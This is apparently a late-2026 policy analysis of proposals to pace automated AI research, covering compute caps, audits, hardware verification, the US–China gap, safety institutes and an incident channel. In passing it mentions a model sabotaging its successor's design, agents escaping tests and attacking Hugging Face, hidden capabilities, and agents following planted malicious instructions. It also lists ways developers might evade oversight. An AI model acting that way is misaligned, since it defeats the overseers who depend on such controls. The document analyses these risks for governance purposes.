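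If Anthropic's results hold up elsewhere, funders have less reason to pay people to propose corrections for faults that benchmarks already measure. Corrections that are easy to produce may not reduce the overall risk, since a developer can use them to release a more powerful system sooner. Finding new faults and building good tests for them is scarcer work. Chen and colleagues found that when agents optimised for a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others, so each fault needs several benchmarks. An independent body should also keep some tests secret, because developers can train their models on any test they can see. The Alignment Project's grants for mathematics and economics also look like a reasonable choice, since work in those fields has no simple score for automated researchers to optimise.

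Anyone with a few chips could repeat the experiments on small models, and Anthropic has published the code. But the experiment closest to real development used an unfinished version of Claude that only Anthropic had, and no grant or cloud credit would have given an outside team access to it. A government that wants independent research on the next generation of systems will have to negotiate access to them or require it by law.

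## Slowing automated AI research until safeguards catch up: the pacing proposals of 2026

Public money can speed up protective research, but developers may still build dangerous systems before anyone learns to control them. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to slow developers down.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast the most advanced capabilities grow while people keep using existing systems. The employees were concerned about AI research done by AI. At its extreme, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors with little or no human input.

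More than 1,000 employees had signed the letter by the following week, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The number later passed 1,300. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, identified three claims underlying the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and an option to pace is a good response. The letter doesn't argue for any of these in detail.

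It also calls for only the ability to slow down, so it could be signed both by people who want a pause now and by people who just want the government to be able to arrange one later. These two groups would probably disagree as soon as anyone drafted a law. Even within the AI Futures Project, some staff think aggressive pacing should start today and others expect little benefit from starting so early, though all of them want a moderate trial.

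Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He warned that within a year an incident like the Hugging Face attack could lead to AI "taking over the entire internet", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). The news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, reported the three steps he proposed:

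1. Every frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company.
2. Developers coordinate how fast they advance.
3. Governments cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The second step may break competition law, and the third depends on governments.

An embedded evaluator could see training runs and internal uses of a model that never lead to a product, which outsiders currently learn about only from the companies. It isn't clear that either company had such evaluators by early December. METR already had employee-level access to systems at Anthropic before the essay appeared, but the AI Futures Project doesn't count this as being embedded, which involves more than a company laptop. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but this was a single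 investigation. An evaluator who is there every day would be more useful for pacing, since a limit on research needs continuous checking.

### How much AI research AI already does

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. The Institute for Progress divides that research into software engineering, which includes writing the code for experiments and training runs, and "research taste", or knowing which experiments are worth running.

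The evidence on software is stronger. Anthropic found that its systems now do much better at a task involving speeding up a model's training than people given the same amount of time. The best evidence on research taste comes from an open problem in AI safety, where Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% over a similar period of five to seven days. The comparison group was very small, Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and progress on the problem was measurable, unlike progress in much research.

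METR has extrapolated such trends in a simple forecast, which has AI doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

But automating research need not make capabilities grow faster. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its models began improving faster with Mythos, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The Institute for Progress mentions two possible reasons why even full automation might only sustain the current trend. Developers may run short of data, and the skills models learn in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work.

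Some well-informed people became more worried in the autumn. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, later led safety work at the American government's AI testing centre. He gave three lectures in November. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast as they can. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

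In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode that campaigns for the state's proposals, Wiblin says full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as the summer of 2027, and that progress might then be two to 20 times as fast as now. Because that range is so wide, it makes sense to prepare for a slowdown without setting limits today that assume a known speed.

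### The mechanisms

The main proposals differ in what they measure, and each measure can be gamed in its own way.

| Proposal | What someone measures | Who enforces it | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A danger threshold that shifts resources | How risky a company's automated research has become | Nobody yet; a federal agency would write guidelines | Argue that its research falls below the threshold |
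| Fixed shares of computing power | The shares used for customers and for published safety research | The federal government, through auditors inside companies | Produce training data while appearing to serve customers |
| Older models only | The age of any model that helps with research | The same | Disguise research as ordinary work |
| A maximum level of risk | Outside estimates of the chance of catastrophe | The same | Put pressure on the assessors |
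| California's cap | The share of computing power that goes to AI systems doing AI research | The state | Relabel the research |
| Checks on hardware | What the chips in a data centre are doing | The parties to an agreement | Tamper with the equipment, or hide a data centre |

### A threshold that shifts resources

Under the Institute for Progress plan, experts would work out which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for how much is too much. The scenario that most worries the institute is a jump in capability as large as that of Claude Mythos every week or every day. If a company's research crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to serving customers and building applications, or to making models safer and society better able to withstand them.

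The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, would write the guidelines with advice from companies. The guidelines would cover how much human oversight automated research needs and how to move researchers and chips without ruining a company. The institute wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and has previously recommended that it have a staff of 184, about six times the present number.

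Both halves of this if-then commitment are unfinished. The institute does not say where the threshold should be or what would induce a company to comply, and it does not ask anyone to promise to follow the guidelines. Starting with a threshold does make sense, because people who doubt that AI can accelerate its own development should have little objection to a rule they expect never to apply. However, Anthropic's experience suggests the threshold will be hard to write, since the company replaced its own definition of automated research in February and qualified it again in July.

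In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who proposed the plan, are also not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, and they worry that a government would do it badly. They therefore favour preparations that would be worth having even without pacing, such as better cybersecurity and more information about how companies use AI in research.

### Limits on research computing

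The AI Futures Project is more willing to recommend limits. Its simplest option is a temporary pause, in which companies must use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. It sees this as a stopgap while the government sets up something better.

One longer-term option would have a company devote at least 70% of its computing power to customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would check the figures. Companies would also have to agree not to train on their customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise, a developer could let a friendly outside firm use its model to generate training data, then buy that data from the firm, and the computing power used to generate it would count as serving a customer.

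Like a compulsory spending rule, the safety share raises the problem of how to define safety research. The AI Futures Project would address this by requiring publication. A company that used its safety share for capability research would pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors. Publication could also make the safety work less relevant, because researchers may avoid working on the newest models if that means revealing how the company built them. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, exempt details such as a model's architecture from publication, and raise the share only if the arrangement seemed to work.

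Another option is to let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If a developer finished a model in January, it could sell the model at once but could not use it for AI research until October. The public would then get to use each new model before it began to speed up the company's own research, and any attempt by the model to sabotage the design of its successor would be delayed. The more AI speeds up research, the larger the rule's effect. Auditors would have to examine what a model was doing to decide whether it counted as AI research, and an engineer could try to evade them by presenting research tasks to the new model as ordinary programming.

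The most ambitious option limits risk directly. Several outside groups would estimate the chance that a company's operations over the coming period lead to catastrophe, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a maximum. A company could then go faster if it showed that its methods were safe. The AI Futures Project gives an example maximum of about 1% a month for each company. With three companies, that adds up to roughly a 40% chance of catastrophe after 17 months. The Project calls this enormously high and compares it with the FAA's limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose the figure because it estimates a 75% risk at full speed and doubts that the United States, acting alone, could get far below 40% without falling behind China.

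No one has a tested method for making such estimates, and a company would have a strong incentive to dispute each one. A rule about shares of computing power is cruder, but an auditor can check it.

The group would begin strict pacing around the time AI fully automates software engineering, when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Its members' median estimates of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

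### California's cap

California's November report proposes something similar to a limit on research computing. The 85-page document focuses partly on recursive self-improvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Wiblin explains that they would file a breakdown every quarter, and that the state could cap the share used by AI systems doing AI research if it judged the risk unacceptable.

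The disclosure would be valuable even if the state never imposed a cap, because nobody outside the companies has comparable figures. But quarterly reporting may be too infrequent. If progress became ten times as fast, each quarter would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now.

How well a cap worked would depend largely on how the law defined AI research. A company could have an engineer approve each experiment that an AI proposed and call the work human research. The definition should cover the experiments as well as the AI agents that design them, since progress depends heavily on how many experiments a company can run. A cap set as a share of a developer's chips would also let automated research grow as the developer added more chips. With a 10% limit, a developer could use 100,000 chips for automated research when it had a million, and 200,000 when it had two million. The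 state would have to keep lowering the share to hold the amount steady. The AI Futures Project's percentages have the same weakness, although the project would adjust them as auditors measured how fast capabilities were rising.

### A pause that the hardware enforces

Within one country, legal penalties and auditors may be enough to enforce a pause, but governments that distrust each other would want to check the machines directly. A pause agreed today would have to rely on crude methods, such as mass inspections or switching off most AI chips. The AI Futures Project would prefer to adapt data centres so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. People could keep using AI during the pause, and inspectors would mainly need to confirm that nobody had undone the changes.

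The Institute for Progress describes four techniques that could help:

- Meters record a data centre's power use, from which an inspector can infer what kind of work it is doing.
- Secure components inside the chips confirm how someone is using them.
- Inspectors rerun a small sample of the work to see whether it matches what the owner declared.
- An AI system that both sides trust examines confidential records, reports only whether anyone broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

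None of these is ready, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them. The institute proposes a contest in which teams get real clusters of chips, sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving another team cheated. This seems a sensible way to find weaknesses before a government relies on the equipment.

Some evasions would remain. A country might have a secret data centre, so intelligence agencies would still have to look for hidden chips. A company could use its existing models to generate training data during the pause, since this is the same activity as answering customers, and train on the data afterwards. Human programmers would also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

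### A tenfold cut, worked through

The AI Futures Project's allocation leaves 5% of computing power for capability research. The project assumes that safety research will accidentally add as much progress as another 5% would, which makes the effective share 10%. That is a tenfold cut for a company that now uses all its computing power for capability research, and a fivefold cut for one that now uses half.

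A tenfold cut does not make progress ten times slower for good, as a simple model of AI takeoff shows. Let *E* be the effective computing power in a company's best model, meaning the computing power that went into it, adjusted for improvements in software. Each year the company adds *T* × *S* to it, where *T* is the computing power it uses for training and *S* is the efficiency of its software. The growth rate of *E* is therefore

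*g* = *TS*/*E*.

If *T* stays constant, *g* changes at the rate *g*(*s* − *g*), where *s* is the growth rate of software efficiency. So *g* moves towards *s*, rising when software improves faster than the model and falling when it improves more slowly.

Suppose that software efficiency and *E* are both growing tenfold a year, and the company then cuts all its research computing by 90%. Training immediately adds a tenth as much as before. The company can also run fewer experiments, so software improves more slowly. Assume that its growth rate drops to a fifth of what it was, or one tenfold improvement every five years. If *E* is 1 at the time of the cut, then *t* years later it is

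*E* = 1 + ½(10^(*t*/5) − 1).

| Time after the cut | Tenfold increases per year | Times slower than before |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.10 | 10 |
| 1 year | 0.12 | 8.2 |
| 3 years | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 5 years | 0.18 | 5.5 |

The growth rate recovers, eventually approaching 0.2, because better software lets the remaining chips do more. After five years *E* has risen to 5.5, a level it would have reached in about nine months without the cut. The company would therefore have gained a little over four years to work on safety.

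The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and the true value depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If they don't become harder to find, software progress slows only as much as the loss of experiments slows research. If they become much harder to find, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten, because the company can no longer make up for missing chips with better software. Simulations using the AI Futures Project's estimates give a median slowdown of about six, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

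These calculations compare the cut with computing power frozen at its current level. Developers keep buying chips, so a lasting limit would slow them by more. The calculations also assume that a company never has to train a new model from scratch, which would be much harder with a tenth of the chips. On the other hand, they assume that the company cuts every kind of research equally, while a clever company would reduce the slowdown by protecting the research that contributed most.

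### Would China overtake?

The usual objection to pacing is that rivals would not join in. House Speaker Mike Johnson raised it in September, when he rejected calls for an emergency session of Congress and said the United States would "lose the race to China".

In December the newsletter ChinaTalk examined what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down. It estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind, in line with Epoch AI's average of about seven months. Epoch measures the gap by public release dates, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, so the article suggests adding about two months.

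Chinese companies are this close partly because they learn from American ones. They train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. They also buy training data a few months later at lower prices, copy techniques that others have proved and sometimes steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. The newsletter estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

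That estimate builds on calculations by the Institute for Progress. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. Past trends suggest that this advantage gives them a lead of 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies close about half of that gap, which leaves 6.5 months, close to Epoch's figure. But the evidence on distillation is scarce, and much of it comes from experiments that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, did with its model R1.

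If these figures are right, a slowdown in America would slow China too. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap between them might hardly change. But the delay wouldn't slow research inside the American companies, and the models available to the public would fall further behind the ones those companies had.

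Limits on research computing would use up some of the American lead. ChinaTalk thinks American companies would probably still stay ahead, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power. As a rough check using the institute's figures, a 16-fold advantage in computing power would by itself support a lead of 13 months. That advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their research computing, this lead would fall to just under 10 months. If they gave up nine-tenths, it would fall to about two months, and drafting could easily remove the rest. Moderate limits therefore look compatible with staying ahead, but the AI Futures Project's strictest limits could not last long without China's participation.

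The project seems to accept this. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely, and expects pacing by one country to gain at most a year or so. It also says the United States could speed up again if China came close.

Three assumptions matter most here:

- **Chips.** The American advantage in computing power has to last. It would shrink if export controls failed, and grow if Chinese companies lost access to rented chips abroad.
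- **Drafting.** Anthropic says that its new protections, which include hiding its models' reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects people to find ways round them. If the protections hold, China will fall further behind anyway. A slowdown would then do less to hold it back, but America would have a longer lead to spend.
- **Coding.** China is closest to America in programming, the skill that matters most for automated research. Hiding a model's reasoning helps less there, because the customer can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. In September, a campaign by Alibaba that collected 151 million exchanges targeted software engineering.

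The risk of theft could reverse the argument. American companies cannot yet protect their models against a determined state, so if they race to build superhuman systems, China might steal those systems. A company that slowed down while it improved its security could end up with a larger lead.

### Other objections

Slowing frontier AI development also delays the benefits of the most advanced systems, such as cures for diseases. The Institute for Progress acknowledges this but argues that pacing can still allow progress much faster than today's. The chips that companies take away from automated research can run existing models for hospitals, scientists and businesses. That is a reasonable answer for the many benefits that existing models can deliver, but not for patients whose treatment depends on a model that nobody has built.

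Some people fear that pacing would give too much power to officials or to the leading companies. Automated research could also concentrate power, if one company's internal models pulled far ahead of everything the public could use. The risk from pacing depends partly on the mechanism. A fixed share of computing power applies to every developer, and if an official lets one break the rule, that will be visible in the records. A limit on estimated risk depends on someone's judgement, so a government could use it to punish a company it dislikes. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June shows that this worry is realistic.

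Pacing could also cause a burst of progress when it ended. In the worked example, restoring the lost computing power after five years would raise the growth rate from 0.18 to 1.8 tenfold increases a year, almost twice the rate before the cut, because software would have kept improving and the chips would all return at once. The burst would be bigger if companies had spent the five years buying more chips. The AI Futures Project has proposed that countries in an international agreement should be able to destroy each other's stored-up computing power if the agreement collapses, though arranging this would itself be dangerous. Restoring computing power gradually would be simpler where a single government is in charge.

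Finally, companies might waste the time gained by slowing down. With a constant limit on research computing, most of that time comes early, when models are less capable. The AI Futures Project would rather have it later, when AI systems could do more of the safety research and mistakes would be more dangerous. But a government that waits for the ideal moment may miss it or change its mind. Christiano would probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and risk management they need to slow down more sharply later.

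In the models of risk compensation, developers may respond to cheaper safety techniques by building more capable systems, which offsets the gains in safety. A pause that set a binding limit on capability would prevent this, even if developers did not make full use of the time.

### Washington refuses, and California may act

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that in late September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. In November, after a series of technical failures that some people blamed on AI, he said "It's life". His officials described the failures as unrelated faults.

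Some members of Congress think Amodei did not go far enough. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, wants to ban self-improving AI and make companies liable, or even criminally responsible, for what their systems do. Representative Ted Lieu asked Johnson to recall the House to pass safety rules. Wiblin doubts that Congress has the votes yet to override a presidential veto.

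California therefore has the most concrete plan, but it may come too late. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The legislature could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra could instead call a special session, where a law passed by a simple majority would take effect about three months after the session closed. Companies may also sue. They could claim that the disclosure rules violate their freedom of speech or that California is regulating business outside its borders.

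The bill might not include the limit on recursive self-improvement. When Becerra welcomed the November report, he named its other main proposals but not this one.

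## Cooperation between governments: the safety institutes, the Singapore Consensus and the US–China channel

A slowdown in AI development that lasted longer than the US lead over China would need China's agreement. So far the two governments have agreed only to talk and to warn each other about AI incidents. Even that raises the question of why a government would help a rival make its AI safer.

### What rivals can share

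The Armstrong race model can be extended to show when helping makes sense. Suppose enmity is 0.5, so a government values its own success at 1 and its rival's at 0.5. The government has a 60% chance of winning with a system that works 80% of the time, and its rival has a 40% chance with a system that works 60% of the time. The race is then worth

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60

to the government. If it gives away a safety method that makes the rival's system as reliable as its own, the value rises to 0.64. The method might also help the rival win. Each percentage point of winning chance that passes to the rival costs the government 0.004, so sharing pays as long as the rival gains less than ten points. But if enmity is 1, the government gains nothing from its rival's safety, and sharing never pays. The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't use the method to build something more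 powerful, as the models of risk compensation suggest it might.

During the Cold War, the United States decided that some sharing was worthwhile. In the 1960s its officials spoke publicly about the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit its own, and they could do so without revealing the design.

For AI, Ben Bucknall and colleagues looked for similar opportunities in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They considered whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other. Ways of verifying an agreement and shared safety procedures came out best. The same three dangers suggest roughly this division for the subjects that came up in 2026:

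| Subject | Fairly safe to share | Risky to share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's escape from a test | How it got out and what kind of safeguard failed | Software flaws that nobody has repaired |
| Hacking ability | Signs that a model is hiding what it can do | The test tasks, which a rival could use for training |
| Biological weapons | Methods of screening orders for synthetic DNA | Results showing which steps a model helps with most |
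| Checks on an agreement | A procedure for confirming what chips are doing | Chip designs |
| Training models to behave | Evidence that a method failed | Working code that also makes models more capable |

### The network of government institutes

Governments that trust each other can share more, and several have set up institutes to do so. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces their history. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and the United States launched its own institute that November. A year later they formed an international network with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea; China is not a member.

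The network has run three joint tests. In the first, a trial in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's open-weight models.

The second, led by Singapore's institute in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and gave them to two open-weight models. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. People and an AI system graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, so a model might refuse a request in one language and comply with it in another. The AI grader's reliability also varied, so a developer relying on automatic grading could miss the problem. Few institutes could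 have done this alone, because it needs native speakers who understand the local context.

The third exercise, later in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The participants focused on how to test agents properly and drew few conclusions about particular models.

The published accounts of the second and third exercises list the network's other nine members but not the United States. By then, several governments were changing their institutes' purposes. In February 2025 Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", though it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a few months later. Kraus reports that its new duties included guarding against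 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The new name describes the network's work fairly well. The network develops and compares ways of testing models, and it has no role in deciding whether companies release them. The two largest institutes still test for severe dangers, and both their governments helped test Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

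The change of aims matters more in CAISI's case. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. DeepSeek could use this finding to improve safety. But CAISI presented it as a reason to prefer American AI, which will not encourage Chinese developers to offer their models for testing.

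### The Singapore Consensus

American and Chinese scientists work together in Singapore, whose government held a second conference on priorities for safety research in May 2026. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), published in July, lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and a Chinese government research academy also contributed. The paper lists nobody from CAISI or DeepSeek.

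A steering committee of 14 people, about a third of them from Chinese institutions, oversaw the writing team that updated the 2025 edition after the conference. Governments did not negotiate the text. The contributors agreed on research priorities, which is much easier than agreeing on rules for companies.

The 2025 edition had three research areas. Bengio and colleagues added a fourth, societal resilience, because a rise in accidents and misuse had shown that prevention was not enough.

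| Area | Examples of priorities |
|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Tests that still work when a model realises it is being tested; secure access for outside testers |
| Building trustworthy systems | Filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data; open models that users cannot easily retrain for harm |
| Control | Ways to monitor and interrupt agents; checks on AI systems that supervise other AI |
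| Societal resilience | Faster repair of software flaws; DNA screening; shared reports of serious hacking incidents |

A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure someone can stop it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some are easier to apply than others. The principles for groups of interacting agents are among the least developed, and such a group carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

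Bengio and colleagues call research on managing AI's risks an "area of mutual interest", citing Bucknall's paper. They think agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what scientists learn would help everyone "at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. This is convincing for the priorities themselves, since a rival gains little from learning that hidden capabilities are a problem. It is less convincing for some of the research they recommend, such as harder tests of hacking ability, which a government might not want to give to a rival. How much sharing helps a rival depends on the result, so someone has to judge each one separately.

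Bengio and colleagues also claim that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. The summer's break-ins mostly support this, since Anthropic's followed a configuration mistake, OpenAI's followed missed warning signs, and carefully isolating test computers is an old technique. But they do not say that every problem has a known solution, and they report that users can consistently get round the safeguards on some models with dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry.

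If the claim is right, more research will not prevent most of these accidents, even if rivals share it. Bengio and colleagues accept this and call for stronger incentives and accountability, which the scientists in Singapore had no power to provide.

### The US–China channel

The American and Chinese governments have that power, and they had talked about AI before. Under President Biden, officials from both countries met in Geneva, and Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to limit AI's part in decisions about nuclear weapons. The new talks began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported a first exchange during the eighth round of those negotiations. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led it.

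Both governments announced the results after Xi's visit to Washington, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House expected the next exchange by November, and the State Council in November. The announcements otherwise nearly match, with both governments promising discussions of risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

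Neither government explained how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, reported that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information each side would provide. China wants the United Nations to remain the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

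For *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the US government broadcaster VOA asked specialists what might trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thought that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

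Triolo also said that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents. Suppose OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face. The company would have detected an autonomous attack within days, and Beijing could have used the channel to ask Washington about it. Washington could not have answered, because OpenAI did not yet know its agents were responsible, and no federal law would then have required it to tell the government. If Beijing had believed it, a truthful "we don't know, but it wasn't us" might still have eased tensions.

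A channel also depends on both governments being willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival will depend on how well each side protects sensitive information.

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges would go beyond warnings about accidents and fall mostly on the safe side of the division above.

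Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent then told an interviewer that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In one sentence he said "any military decisions", but in others he limited the agreement to major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

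Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China threatened countermeasures. The AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, so a dispute over chips or minerals could interrupt them, even if Bessent is right that there is no contradiction between competing over AI and keeping people in control of weapons.

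*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next US–China AI dialogue. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri urged both sides to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. No public account of the dialogue seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

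### Safety policies at Chinese developers

Abiri's topic would suit China, which already regulates releases. Since August 2023, companies have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The rules mainly concern content. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that a model must, among other things, uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. A model could pass the assessment and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

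Chinese officials do take such dangers seriously. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidance adopted that September divides AI incidents into four levels of severity and sets out how companies should prepare for, detect, contain and recover from them. A separate, non-binding governance framework mentions weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

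The companies' own promises are less specific. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 added misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. As Zhang and colleagues describe the pledges, neither sets a capability level at which a company must stop. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results.

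The closest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety policy comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, which published a framework in July 2025 as a model for other developers to adopt. It has yellow lines, which call for more safeguards and oversight, and red lines, which can lead a developer to restrict further work or release. One red line for biology is making harmful agents easier to acquire. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised at the Seoul summit or afterwards to publish policies with thresholds, but METR's December 2025 list included none of them.

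Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require such policies and argue that they would fit the existing emergency system. Companies would set thresholds and safeguards in the prevention phase and run the tests in the monitoring phase. China would have an advantage in enforcing the policies because its regulators already decide whether many models can reach the public. By contrast, California and the EU already require large developers to plan for catastrophe, but companies there do not need a licence to release a model.

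### Have democracies retreated?

In August 2025, Kraus argued that liberal democracies were abandoning international work on AI safety. A G7 statement on AI that summer did not contain the word "safety", although the group had written a code of conduct for developers two years earlier. The 2025 summit in Paris concentrated on investment, and NATO called for faster adoption of new technology. Kraus attributed much of this to the Trump administration but pointed out that France had turned against strict European rules in 2023, when the French developer Mistral was growing.

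Some of the evidence from late 2026 supports him. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", and the United States has no federal law requiring developers to report incidents. The September agreement with China partly restores contacts that existed under Biden.

Other evidence does not fit so well. The European Commission has begun to use its powers over developers, the institutes kept testing models together after the name changes, and Trump's treasury secretary wants to exchange testing methods with China. Kraus also noted exceptions in 2025, including Britain's first AI dialogue with China, but he thought they were becoming rarer. The summer's break-ins probably helped reverse that trend by giving even a government opposed to regulation a reason to want warnings from abroad.

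The American government has therefore retreated from shared rules more than from cooperation. It will discuss accidents and testing, which require few concessions from it, but it resists anything that would limit its companies. This willingness to talk would be enough for an incident channel, provided the government first required American developers to report accidents to it.
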